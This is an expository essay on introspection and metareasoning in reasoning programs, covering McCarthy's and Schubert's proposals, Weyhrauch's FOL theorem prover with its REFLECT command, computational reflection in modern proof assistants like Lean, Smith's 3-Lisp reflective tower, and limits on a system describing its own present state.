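# Whether an AI system can reason soundly about its own reasoning and the time it takes

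## What it means for a program to know its own reasoning

A reasoning system is a program that holds information and draws conclusions from it. Some reasoning systems also hold information about themselves, such as what they believe, which questions they have left open, how they reached a conclusion, and how long they have been working. AI researchers call this ability introspection, reflection or metareasoning. Their examples include theorem provers and logics from the 1970s through the 1990s and today's language models, which can write out pages of reasoning before they answer.

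The ability has everyday uses. If a program can tell that someone's telephone number isn't in its memory, it can stop searching and open a directory. It can also change its method if it can tell that it keeps proving the same thing. But a program can also describe itself wrongly and then act on the mistake.

### A description that goes out of date

Suppose a program holds two sentences, p and "if p then q", where p is "it is raining" and q is "the street is wet". The program works in steps, and in each step it applies its rules of inference once to everything it holds. At step 0 it holds only those two sentences, and at step 1 it has derived q.

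The sentence "I do not believe q" is true at step 0 and false at step 1 because of the program's own thinking, since the rain and the street have not changed. Writing the sentence down also takes a step. If the program finds no q among its sentences at step 0 and records "I do not believe q", the record appears at step 1 along with q, so it is already false. A dated version, "I did not believe q at step 0", stays true. Step logic, a formalism from around 1990 that counts its own steps, dates its reports of ignorance this way.

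People have a similar difficulty. Marvin Minsky, in *Self-Examination*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, compared knowing one's own mental state to photographing something that moves too fast, because each attempt to reflect on the state changes it. Programs have less difficulty because they can save their state and examine the saved copy. John McCarthy pointed out that programmers can make every component of a machine's state readable by the program itself. For this reason, he expected in *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) that computers would surpass people in self-awareness. A program can even have a complete copy of its own code. John Case's *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so there is no infinite regress of copies within copies. However, a program can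 have its own code without knowing what that code will conclude.

### Beliefs, and sentences about beliefs

A program of this kind has a belief store, which is the set of sentences it currently holds as true. In the simplest case, the program believes q if q is in the store. Reasoning about the world, such as inferring from rain that the streets are wet, happens at the object level, while reasoning about that reasoning happens at the metalevel. The sentence "I do not believe q" belongs to the metalevel. Many programs never reason at the metalevel. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) allowed for systems that have a few beliefs but no belief that they have any.

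Positive introspection is knowing that one believes something, and negative introspection is knowing that one does not. Many logics of belief make both easy by assuming logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner already believes everything its beliefs imply. An omniscient reasoner would believe q at step 0, so the trouble with the wet street could not arise. No real program is omniscient. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, replaced this idealisation with an initial set of beliefs and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. Konolige (1985), in *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, then addressed a robot's knowledge of its own beliefs.

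A sentence that refers carelessly to another sentence can produce nonsense. McCarthy (2004), in *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, described a robot that does not know Mike's telephone number. Suppose the robot represents this as "I do not know Telephone(Mike)", where Telephone(Mike) stands for the number itself. Logic normally lets equal terms replace each other, so if the number is 321-758000, the robot may infer "I do not know 321-758000", which is meaningless. McCarthy proposed using a separate symbol for the concept of Mike's number.

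A common alternative is a quotation name, a term that names a sentence or other expression so that other sentences can refer to it. Lenhart Schubert's *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (2005) uses quotation to explain what it means to know a phone number. On this account, a robot knows Bill's number if it holds a sentence that gives the digits, but not if it holds only "Bill has the easiest phone number" without knowing which number that is.

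### Three things "sound" can mean

Logicians call a rule sound when it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. In discussions of self-knowledge, the word can refer to three different things, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the system's self-reports, its statements about its own state or processing, are true. Schubert's paper includes a session with a small program that Aaron Kaplan wrote using EPILOG, a system for reasoning in a language close to English. When the user asks what it can do, the program answers that it can converse with humans and help solve transportation problems. The second claim was false. The developers had put it into the knowledge base to show that the program could use such information, and the program derived its answer correctly from that false premise. The program lacked a causal connection, a link by which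 a system's state determines its self-description and changes to the description change the system.

Another question is whether conclusions drawn from true self-reports are also true. A robot that remembers no telephone call may truthfully report this and conclude that nobody called, but the conclusion can be false if the robot was out of earshot. A program can likewise reach a false conclusion if it uses "I do not believe q" at step 1 because the sentence was true at step 0.

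A program's report "I have proved p" can be true while p is false, if the axioms or rules behind the proof are unsound. To rule this out, the program must reason about its own axioms and rules, usually using only those same axioms and rules. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, provided a program can list its axioms. Logicians call a statement or rule a reflection principle if it links what a theory proves to what is true, or links a theory to its metatheory. A program that trusts its own proofs relies on some such principle, even if its designers never wrote one down.

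### Steps, seconds and work remaining

Knowledge of time also comes in three kinds. The easiest to obtain is the number of steps taken, which a program can track exactly by adding one to a counter in each round. This count is a poor measure of elapsed seconds, because a step may take longer as the store grows, or less time on a faster machine.

A program has to get wall-clock time, the time in seconds measured outside the computation, from a clock, and it must be able to read that clock while its main work is under way. For this reason, McCarthy's *Notes on Self-Awareness* makes an interrupt system the main technical requirement for awareness of ongoing processes. An interrupt is a hardware signal that suspends a running program. A clock interrupt lets a supervising program take over at set times, inspect the suspended program and perhaps modify it. Such hardware became standard only in the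 mid-1960s.

It is much harder for a program to know how much work remains. Alan Turing proved that no program can always decide whether a given program will ever halt. McCarthy (2006), in a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, described a version for finite times. Suppose a predictor D could take any program, its input and a number n, and correctly answer, in far fewer than n steps, whether the program halts within n steps. One could then build a program D′ that runs D on D′ itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers that D′ will halt within n steps, D′ keeps running past n. If D answers that it won't, D′ stops at once, which is still within n steps because D finished early. Either way, D's answer is wrong, so no such predictor can exist. A program can always find out whether it would halt within n steps by simulating itself for n steps, but it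 cannot always find out sooner.

Even if a program cannot always predict how long its reasoning will take, it may still make useful estimates. In *consciousness*, a message to an AI mailing list, McCarthy (1987) observed that people can often predict whether a problem will be easy or hard for them, and he wanted programs to have a similar ability. He later gave the example of a reasoning program that hands a problem to a specialised theorem prover and checks the intermediate results from time to time. If too many are redundant, it restarts the prover with a restriction on the kinds of sentence it may generate. McCarthy wanted SNARK, a theorem prover by Mark Stickel, to detect for itself that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. SNARK could not predict its finishing time from this, but it would have a good reason to change its approach.

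### McCarthy's requirements for a robot

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, reduced self-consciousness in AI to something a programmer could work on: a program has it when it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. He set out which kinds in several places, among them McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of a book in which the physicist Roger Penrose argued that computers cannot have awareness or understanding. Besides observing its body and internal variables such as the state of its power supply, the robot should be able to:

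- keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, so that it can refer to its past beliefs, observations and actions;
- observe its goals and form sentences about them;
- observe its intentions, which make some possibilities irrelevant;
- observe how it arrived at its beliefs, most of which will be uncertain, so that it can revise them;
- answer the question "Why don't I believe p?";
- treat its whole mental state up to the present as an object;
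- know which goals it can currently achieve and what its choices are.

Many programs of the time already stored information about their own reasoning but could not reason about it. A planning program might keep a stack of subgoals, but McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, wanted the stack to be "observable and not merely obeyable". Reason maintenance systems recorded which beliefs each belief came from, but in a form that the program could not use as premises. In both cases, McCarthy wanted the program to store this information as sentences it could reason with like any other fact.

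The hardest thing for the robot to infer about the telephone number is that it does not know it and cannot get it by reasoning. Ordinary deduction is enough to infer that it knows the number or can get it by some procedure. But to infer the opposite, the robot must show that no sentence giving the number follows from what it holds. An inconsistent theory implies every sentence, so showing that even one sentence does not follow would prove the theory consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore used relative consistency, as Gödel had in set theory. The robot infers that if its theory is consistent, then the number does not follow. It never proves that the theory is consistent, but the conditional conclusion is good enough for deciding to open a directory.

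McCarthy (1995), in a version of the robot paper revised up to 2002, wrote that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot settle a question from memory and must seek information externally. McCarthy (2000), in *Concepts of Logical AI*, proposed a mental situation calculus for such reasoning. The situation calculus is a logic in which each action leads from one situation to the next. In the mental version, the events are observations and inferences, and the robot can conclude that it does not yet have the information it needs, though its next inference may supply it. McCarthy offered this as a specification, with preliminary fragments of a logical language, and said that no existing program had the kind of consciousness he described, though some had components of it.

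### Schubert's extension

Schubert wrote his 2005 paper for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and presented it as variants of and additions to McCarthy's proposals. He asked for "explicit" self-awareness, meaning that the agent must hold its self-knowledge in a readable form, be able to display it, preferably in ordinary language, and reason with it exactly as it reasons with everything else. He also wanted a richer language than McCarthy's first-order logic, one that could express "most of my programs are probably bug-free". Finally, he wanted the agent to be able to summarise its own history, though he admitted that he found it puzzling how people do this.

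His largest departure concerns introspection. In Kaplan and Schubert's (2000) model of belief, an agent stores information with a mechanism called TELL and retrieves it with one called ASK. ASK may do a fair but limited amount of inference. Most people would agree at once that Copenhagen is north of Rome, perhaps without ever having considered it, but nobody believes that 4567 is prime until they have done some arithmetic. To find out whether it knows a sentence, the agent runs ASK on it, which returns YES if the agent knows the sentence and NO if it does not.

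This makes negative introspection easy. McCarthy treated the robot's ignorance of a number as a claim about every deduction it could ever make, which involved consistency, whereas Schubert's agent only has to see that one limited search returned NO. But the result is also weaker. When asked whether 76543 is prime, Schubert's imaginary robot replies that it does not immediately know, thinks, and then reports that the number is prime and that it now knows this. ASK would also return NO for Mike's telephone number, which no amount of thinking would reveal. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs further knowledge about which questions thinking can settle.

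Schubert's example of a robot inferring that nobody phoned suggests where such knowledge might come from. Some systems assume that a statement is false whenever they fail to derive it. Schubert called this extremely hazardous because the system may never finish trying to derive the statement, and because the rule relies on an unstated assumption that the system's knowledge is complete. His robot makes the assumption explicit. It believes that it will hear any phone that rings while it is conscious and within earshot, and that it will remember the ring for at least several days. Its records show that it was conscious and within earshot for the whole period. Since it remembers no call, it concludes that there was none. If it turns out that someone did call, the robot can check its premises for the false one.

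*Notes on Self-Awareness* contains a formula of the same type, in which a machine knows that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. Such a machine can infer from the absence of a warning that the battery is not low, but it cannot do so if it knows its sensor may have failed. In both examples, negative introspection is only as reliable as the system's knowledge of its own senses and memory, which must come from a source such as a designer, records or tests.

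These proposals raise four questions about any system that describes its own reasoning. Can it observe its stored sentences, its proofs, its running code, or only the text it has produced so far? (For language models, another question is whether they have privileged access, meaning knowledge of their own state that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs could not have.) How late does the observation arrive, and can the state change in the meantime? Does the observation's correctness rest on a theorem, the construction of the machine, an assumption by the designer, or a record of past accuracy? How many steps or seconds does the observation take away from work on the problem itself?

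## FOL, a theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs

McCarthy wanted a program to hold information about its own reasoning as sentences it could reason with. Richard Weyhrauch, at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had built a program in the 1970s that did this for rules of inference. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978) describes the program, called FOL after first-order logic, and a journal article followed in 1980. FOL helps a user construct proofs. The user declares a vocabulary, states axioms and then types commands, each of which applies a rule. FOL carries out the step and prints the new line, with the numbers of any assumptions it depends on.

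### A theory with running code attached

FOL stores a theory as a language, a set of facts (its belief store) and a simulation structure, which is the computable part of a model. In logic, a model supplies the objects and relations that a language is about, and so makes every sentence true or false. No program can hold a full model of arithmetic, because the truth of a sentence about all numbers may depend on infinitely many cases. A simulation structure therefore contains only algorithms, including one that recognises the objects, some that compute functions, and others that test relations and return "true", "false" or "don't know".

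FOL distinguishes a number from the numeral that names it, as Weyhrauch showed with a deliberately limited example. The example's language has the numerals "2" and "3", its addition works for all numbers, and its test for "less than" covers only two cases, giving true for 2 < 3 and false for 5 < 2. FOL can evaluate 2 < 3 but not 5 < 2, because the numeral "5" has no interpretation. It can still find that 2 + 3 < 2 is false, because the addition algorithm produces the number five and the test covers that case.

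Semantic attachment links a symbol to a piece of code. If the user attaches "+" to the addition routine of LISP, the programming language underneath, FOL can compute 2 + 3 without deriving the answer from axioms. Attached code works only on expressions without variables, so FOL's evaluator combines it with rewriting by equations. For example, the evaluator needs both to compute that the factorial of 3 is 6, where factorial is defined by an equation that first tests whether the number is 0. Attachments alone can't evaluate it because the factorial symbol has none, and rewriting alone expands the equation forever because it never establishes that 3 = 0 is false.

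### META and the REFLECT command

One of FOL's theories, META, is about theories. Its axioms define what counts as a term, a formula or a theorem. META also needs a simulation structure, and Weyhrauch saw that one already existed. The formulas and proofs that META describes are data in FOL's memory, and FOL's code contains routines for taking them apart and putting them together. The META symbol mkand, for instance, runs the routine that joins two formulas with "and". This gives FOL a causal connection for its syntax, since it computes its descriptions of formulas from the formulas themselves.

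A reflection principle connects META to the theory it describes. If the theory contains a sentence w that depends on no assumptions, FOL may assert THEOREM("w") in META, where "w" is a quotation name for the sentence. FOL may also infer w in the theory from THEOREM("w") in META.

The simplest example uses a fact in META named ANDI: for any two theorems, the formula that joins them with "and" is also a theorem. Suppose that T1 and T2 are theorems of arithmetic. The user types REFLECT ANDI T1,T2, and FOL proceeds as follows:

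1. It switches to META, looks up ANDI and finds that it begins with "for all" and two variables that range over theorems.
2. It switches back to arithmetic and fetches the data structures for T1 and T2.
3. In META, it creates two new constants, t1 and t2, and attaches those data structures to them.
4. It puts the constants into ANDI, which gives THEOREM(mkand(wffof(t1), wffof(t2))). Here wffof extracts the formula from a theorem.
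5. It evaluates this expression. THEOREM has no attachment, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is a theorem. But the part inside the brackets does have a value, namely the joined formula.
6. It applies the reflection principle for THEOREM and adds the joined formula to the facts of arithmetic.

FOL already had a built-in rule for "and", so REFLECT adds nothing here. It helps when a fact in META replaces a long proof. One such fact is that a formula whose only connective is "if and only if" is a theorem if each of its sentence letters occurs an even number of times. FOL can then count letters instead of searching for a proof.

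### Solving n + 2 = 7 twice

In an ordinary FOL proof, the user assumes n + 2 = 7 as line 1. Line 2 applies the theorem that equal numbers remain equal when one subtracts the same number from both, which gives "if n + 2 = 7, then (n + 2) − 2 = 7 − 2". In the second equation, the evaluator regroups the left side as n + (2 − 2), simplifies it to n, and computes 5 on the right. Line 3 is therefore "if n + 2 = 7, then n = 5", and line 4 is n = 5, which depends on assumption 1.

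To avoid repeating this for every equation, the user can teach FOL a general method in META. The first part defines a linear equation by its form. The formula must be an equality, with a sum or difference on the left and a numeral on the right. The sum or difference must consist of the variable followed by a numeral. For a sum, the number on the right must also be greater than the one on the left, so that a solution exists among the natural numbers. (This is stricter than necessary, as it also excludes n + 2 = 2, whose solution is 0.)

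The second part defines a function, solve. If the left side of the equation is a sum, solve subtracts the left-hand number from the right-hand one, and if it is a difference, solve adds them. The third part is a fact named SOLVE: if a line of the theory is a linear equation in x, then the formula "x = the result of solve" is a theorem. The user returns to arithmetic and types REFLECT SOLVE 1. FOL checks the form of line 1, computes 7 − 2 and prints n = 5, which again depends on assumption 1.

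Weyhrauch described this as FOL learning to solve equations. The method is a set of sentences, so FOL can both apply it and reason about it in META. Weyhrauch also sketched a further theory about META for stating heuristics, such as which form of induction to try. That was the only example in the report that FOL had not yet run.

### Where soundness comes from

The REFLECT command does not establish that SOLVE is true. Weyhrauch let the user either prove a metatheorem or assert it without proof, and in this example the user asserted it. If the user had swapped the plus and minus in solve, the equation n + 2 = 7 would still have the right form, so FOL would compute 7 + 2 and conclude that n = 9.

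The mistake would then affect all of arithmetic. FOL could turn the result into a theorem without assumptions, "if n + 2 = 7, then n = 9", and substitute 5 for n. Since 5 + 2 = 7, FOL could conclude that 5 = 9 and use that contradiction to prove any sentence. Like Kaplan's program that claimed it could solve transportation problems, FOL would have reasoned correctly from a false premise about itself.

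Weyhrauch thought "the teacher told me" could be a reasonable justification, but suggested others. The user could have FOL construct an ordinary proof of each answer, or have it assert the answer at once and construct the proof only on request. The user could also ask FOL to prove in META that `solve` always gives a solution.

Even a proof in META relies on the code that users attach. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) points out that FOL does not check this code, which might compute 1 + 1 as 1. Italian researchers rebuilt FOL as GETFOL and tried to determine which proof strategies were safe.

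Logicians had studied reflection principles for another purpose, to make theories stronger. *Reflection in Logical Systems* (Matthews, 1992) sets out the basic form, local reflection, which adds to a theory every sentence of the form "if A is provable, then A". By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove such a sentence about its own proofs only when it can already prove A, so adding them all usually strengthens the theory.

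FOL's reflection principle lets it conclude A once META, its theory about proofs, has proved THEOREM("A"). If META proves only true claims about which proofs exist, then A already had an ordinary proof, so the rule saves work without adding theorems. Harrison called this computational reflection, to distinguish it from logical reflection, which adds a principle that can prove new theorems.

### Harrison's assessment

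Theorem provers have little use for extra logical strength, so Harrison mainly asked whether they needed computational reflection to be fast enough. The alternative was the method of Edinburgh LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and research assistants developed in the mid-1970s. In an LCF-style prover, users can write any program to search for a proof, but only a few primitive rules can create an object of the type "theorem". HOL, the prover Harrison knew best, had eight such rules. An equation solver in HOL could find the answer 5 by any method, but would then have to build a proof from the primitive rules. If someone swapped plus and minus in the solver's code, its attempt to prove n = 9 would fail, and no false theorem would result.

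Critics said that expanding everything into primitive steps was too slow for large problems, but Harrison found no theoretical result or case study to support this. Much of a prover's time goes into search, which needs no primitive inferences, and a search through millions of formulas may end in a short proof. As a difficult test, Harrison implemented binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of logical formulas, in the LCF style. His version ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation, which he considered significant but not outrageous. Expansion was a more serious problem for arithmetic with large numbers.

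A user of reflection might prove a mathematical description of a procedure correct and then run code that differed from it. When Robert Boyer and J Moore added verified simplifiers to their prover NQTHM in 1981, they had to guard against a LISP dialect in which large integers silently wrapped round to wrong values. NQTHM was the only major practical prover that had used reflection, and its users rarely used it. Harrison concluded that presenting reflection as a practical necessity seemed naive.

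Defenders of reflection reply that it lets a prover adopt new, faster rules without losing rigour. The user proves a rule correct once, and each later use requires only a computation. Harrison accepted that this was attractive in principle but doubted that provers needed it. Whether they do depends on the size of the computations, which have grown much larger since 1995.

### What proof assistants do now

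Reflection is now common. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, lists proof assistants that support it, including Agda, Idris, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, and describes it as the dominant style of automation in Agda. Most of this work doesn't use a separate theory like META. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) explains the usual technique in the proof assistant Lean 4. The user writes a function inside the logic and proves that it returns "true" only for objects with a certain property. Lean can then show that a particular object has the property just by evaluating the function. Harrison had already observed that expressive logics allow this without any extension.

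The technique is not always faster than building explicit proofs. *Verified and Optimized Implementation of Orthologic Proof Search* (2025) compares two versions of a procedure in the Coq proof assistant, for a logic related to Boolean logic. The version that builds explicit proofs was faster in practice but used more memory, so the result partly supports Harrison. *PBLean* (2026), a Lean tool for checking solutions to problems with yes-or-no variables, also offers both methods. Its results favor the other side, because its explicit proofs do not scale beyond small instances.

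Users of reflection must also choose what evaluates the function. Lean's kernel can do it without requiring additional trust, but it is slow. The command native_decide instead runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. Kaufmann and Saccomani used native_decide to certify 192 circuits that multiply 64-bit numbers, each in under seven minutes. The kernel could not have done this in practice, so they also trust Lean's compiler for that one evaluation.

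*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) used both methods on a far larger scale. The theorem is that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones, with arithmetic modulo 2, takes at least 23 multiplications. In the first proof, compiled checkers ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel would have, and added 4,381,047 axioms, each stating that a checker had returned "true".

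Lean finds compiled code by name and does not check that it matches the current definition. When Tomar tested this with a toy checker whose compiled version was out of date, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction. Harrison saw the same weakness in FOL's attachments. Tomar guarded against it by recording a digital fingerprint of the code, and then produced a second proof in which the kernel evaluated everything, after replacing the largest enumeration with others that totaled a tenth of its size. The second proof took about 530,000 processor-hours, compared with 478,000 for the first.

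Lean does let users see what a proof relies on. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) complained that the axioms behind native_decide covered an unlimited set of compiler extensions, including code that users attach to functions. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that Lean would instead record each compiled result as its own axiom, so users now see each result when they list a theorem's axioms. By contrast, the line FOL printed for n = 5 listed assumption 1 but not SOLVE or the attached code. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, rejects proofs that use native_decide, as do some separate projects, such as *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026).

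Users still have to trust the kernel itself. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes how the prover HOL Light verified its own kernel of about 400 lines. Because of Gödel's theorem, this required an extra axiom, which asserts that a very large infinite set exists.

### What FOL can report about itself

META is a theory, so it can also describe itself. Weyhrauch gave META a constant, Meta, and attached that constant to the data structure that stores META. When FOL is working inside META, the command REFLECT ANDI ANDI ANDI produces a theorem that joins ANDI to itself with "and". FOL uses the first ANDI as a rule and treats the other two as names of facts. FOL can therefore produce statements about the form of its own sentences, and about its theorems and proofs.

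However, these reports can go out of date. If a user asks META twice in a row for the largest step number in its own proof, it gives two different answers, because recording the first answer adds a step. In ordinary logic, an inference adds to what one has proved without changing the objects under discussion, but here it changes them too. Weyhrauch concluded that such systems needed a new idea of what a valid rule of inference is, and that the existing FOL code could not adequately implement one.

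FOL also cannot represent how long a proof search has been running. META, as Weyhrauch described it, has terms for formulas and finished derivations but none for an evaluation in progress. If a user supplies x + y = y + x as a rewriting rule, the simplifier swaps the two sides forever, and FOL has no sentence to describe this. REFLECT does not help, because it adds a fact only after its evaluation has finished.

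If a constant "now" were attached to the computer's clock, FOL would record now = 100 and later now = 101, and could then prove that 100 = 101. Even if each reading were dated, FOL would still need a way to interrupt the evaluator and examine its running state. 3-Lisp was designed to give its programs this ability.

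## 3-Lisp, a language whose programs can inspect their own execution

FOL had no way to examine an evaluation while it was running, and most programming languages share this limit. A program can inspect its data, and a LISP program can also inspect its own code, but neither can access the interpreter, which carries out the code. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), a doctoral thesis at MIT, gave programs that access in a dialect of LISP called 3-Lisp. Brian Cantwell Smith had the idea in 1976 while trying to describe a knowledge representation language in that same language. He turned to LISP in 1981 and had a working version within weeks, then needed the rest of the year to explain in plain English why he had built it that way.

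Smith required three things of such a language. At any point in a computation, a program must be able to obtain, inspect and alter a full description of the computation's state. It must be able to resume the computation from that description, altered or not. The procedures that handle these descriptions must themselves be describable in the same way, to any depth.

### Inspecting a division

3-Lisp describes a computation by the expression the interpreter is working on, an environment and a continuation. The environment is a list that pairs each variable with what it stands for. The continuation is what remains to be done once the expression has a value. For example, while the interpreter works on 2 + 3 in (2 + 3) × 4, the continuation is "multiply the result by 4". 3-Lisp represents the continuation as a function, so a program can call it with any value.

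An ordinary procedure receives the values of its arguments. A reflective procedure receives the unprocessed expressions, together with the current environment and continuation, and it runs as if it were part of the interpreter. Maes, in *Computational reflection*, an introduction to the subject, gives a small example, called value-or-one here for short. It looks up a variable and supplies 1 if the variable has no value. Suppose a program sets x to 36, never sets y, and divides x by (value-or-one y):

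1. The interpreter finds that x is 36 and moves on to (value-or-one y).
2. Because value-or-one is reflective, the interpreter does not try to evaluate y, which would cause an error. It passes on the name y, an environment in which x is 36, and the continuation "divide 36 by this value and return the result".
3. The procedure searches the environment for y and finds nothing, so it sets y to 1.
4. It calls the continuation with 1, and the division gives 36.

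If the program had set y to 12, the procedure would have found 12 in the environment and passed it to the same continuation, which would have returned 3.

A reflective procedure can also ignore the continuation, as 3-Lisp's QUIT does to end the computation. CATCH stores the continuation under a name so that the program can jump back to that point later. Even IF is a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp, because it has to evaluate the condition first and then process only one of the two remaining expressions.

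Such procedures handle both expressions and the things that expressions stand for, which are easy to confuse in ordinary LISP. LISP evaluates 2 + 2 to the numeral 4, which stands for the same number, but evaluates a quotation name to the expression it names. Smith therefore replaced evaluation with simplification, which never changes what an expression stands for. A 3-Lisp program moves between a name and the thing named only when the programmer explicitly tells it to.

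### An infinite tower on a finite machine

The interpreter that value-or-one joins is itself a 3-Lisp program, and its three main procedures take up fewer than thirty lines. Something must run this program too, so *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) numbers the levels. The user's program is at level 0, and the interpreter that runs it is at level 1. Another copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on without end. All the copies have the same code, but each has its own environment and continuation.

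The tower meets Smith's third requirement. Value-or-one runs at level 1. If it called another reflective procedure, the second procedure would run at level 2 and receive the environment and continuation of value-or-one.

A finite machine can run the tower because, above some level, each copy of the interpreter only processes the standard interpreter code. Des Rivières called such levels "boring", and one conventional program, which he named G, can stand in for all of them. G can run an ordinary program directly. A program that uses value-or-one needs one real copy of the interpreter between G and itself, so that the user's procedure has somewhere to run. If the program's reflective procedures call reflective procedures of their own, it needs two copies. Only a program that keeps moving up the tower forever needs infinitely many copies, and it never finishes, like a procedure that calls itself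 forever.

G cannot always determine in advance how many copies it needs. In the simplest scheme, G starts with none and restarts the whole computation with one more copy whenever it meets user code that belongs at a higher level. In a better scheme, G avoids the restart by working out what state the next level would be in if it had been running from the beginning, and continues from there. It can also drop back down when the user's code has finished, if that code has left nothing at the higher level that will matter later. According to des Rivières, this condition is very hard to check for an arbitrary reflective language, but the form of 3-Lisp's interpreter makes efficient shifting between levels possible.

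### Six properties of reflection

Smith expected any reflective system to have six properties:

- Its self-descriptions have a causal connection to its behaviour.
- Its self-knowledge depends on a theory of itself.
- It can describe its state only as it was a moment earlier.
- It gains finer control over its behaviour but becomes less efficient.
- It never reaches a fully detached viewpoint. When it brings part of its background into view, a new background takes over, just as people who stop to define a disputed word have to use other words.
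- Its reflective ability belongs to the core of the language, and programmers cannot add it to a language that lacks it.

### Causal connection

Maes illustrated causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system stores a description of itself, and a change to either the system or the description must change the other.

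A model alone does not provide this link. Any general-purpose language can express a model of its own interpreter, and McCarthy's first report on LISP contained one. But changing the model does not change the interpreter that is actually running. For this reason, Smith held that programmers could not add reflection to a language afterwards.

He gave a similar example from theorem proving. A repair program might benefit from the rule that the power supply works unless there is proof that it does not. A user could write a sentence for a standard theorem prover stating that p is derivable whenever "not p" is not. The sentence might correctly describe another prover that makes such default assumptions, but the standard prover would still not assume p.

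3-Lisp gets its causal connection from using the same interpreter program to describe the computation and to carry it out, so Maes saw no risk that the description and the computation could disagree. On a real machine, however, G replaces most of the tower. The description is accurate only if G behaves exactly as the missing copies of the interpreter would have, and ensuring this is up to whoever wrote G.

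Changes based on an accurate description can also be unwise. Maes pointed out that a variable without a value is often a sign of a programming mistake. A procedure such as value-or-one would hide a misspelt name by replacing it with 1.

### A theory of oneself

A 3-Lisp program can refer to its environment because Smith's account of how LISP works includes environments. Programs in an ordinary LISP cannot handle environments as objects, and the lambda calculus, the mathematical system behind LISP, does not use them. A language designer with a different theory would have given programs different things to inspect.

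Maes showed how much this choice matters by comparing three interpreters that all describe LISP correctly. The shortest represents the environment and the continuation explicitly but treats evaluation as a single act, so a program that uses it as a self-description cannot examine how evaluation works. A longer one specifies how to evaluate each kind of expression, and a program could use it to change the rules for looking up variables, but it leaves the continuation implicit. The last, which Maes took from Gerald Sussman, describes registers and memory addresses. It is suited to questions about time and storage but leaves the recursive structure of evaluation implicit.

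3-Lisp's own theory is also incomplete, because its interpreter program does not show how the system handles errors, input and output, or garbage collection (the automatic recovery of unused memory). A program can therefore have an exact description of its environment and continuation but no way to determine why it has paused.

### Whether a program can describe its present state

Smith's claim that a process sees itself only as it was "just a moment earlier" needs testing, because a program can know one part of itself, its own text, completely. Case's robot needed a mirror to copy its own program, but a program can obtain its full text without one, by the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem.

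A program can output its own full text if it is built in two parts, a body and a description. In the layout given in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the body carries out the computation and the description encodes the body. When the program runs, the body decodes the description to recover its own text, then places the description, which it already has, next to that text to form the whole program. Because the description encodes only the body and not itself, this avoids the regress illustrated in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020), where a command that prints some text does not print itself, and a further command to print the first is also missing from the output. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proved a general version of the result but warned that a complete self-description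 is "no entitlement to omniscience".

A program's text can stay fixed while it runs, but its state changes, and recording a description of the state changes it too. Suppose a computer with 1,000 memory cells sets aside 400 of them for a record of its present state. A literal copy of all 1,000 cells will not fit. Compression helps with some states, and a suitably arranged memory could even contain a correct description of itself, much as Kleene's program contains its own text. But no scheme works for every state, because two states can have the same 400 cells in the record and differ in the other 600. The record cannot show which of the two is the present one.

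Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a theorem of this kind for physics, showing that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve deterministically. For a computer, this means that extra speed or memory will not let a program distinguish all the possible present states of the whole machine, which includes the program's own record.

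The theorem still allows a program to have its own text and, with enough room, to keep a complete record of a past state. The program can also describe the present state of another part of the machine, since that part does not contain the record. A second computer could record everything about the first, but it would then have the same problem with itself. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* makes this point about a closely related result.

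Breuer's theorem does not concern prediction either. The limits on prediction come from separate arguments, such as Turing's on halting. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, traces the use of such arguments in physics to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour.

Some physical limits on self-measurement matter little to programs. Svozil derived one by assuming that every measurement changes what it measures, but he accepted that in classical physics the change could in principle be arbitrarily small. A program can read a memory cell without changing its contents, but it has to find somewhere to store the result.

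Smith's claim is therefore right about the process as a whole, but the delay does less harm than the claim might suggest. The division at level 0 stops when value-or-one starts. Because 3-Lisp has only one active processor, nothing else can change the division before it resumes, so the environment and continuation describe it exactly until then. They do not describe the state of value-or-one itself. A procedure at level 2 could examine that state, but its own state would then be unexamined.

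### How inspection distorts timing

Smith's list of things that ordinary programs cannot refer to includes how long they have been working on the current problem. The environment and continuation in 3-Lisp do not supply this either, since they hold values and remaining work but no times. A programmer would have to add code that reads the clock before and after the task, or write a variant of the interpreter that counts the expressions it processes.

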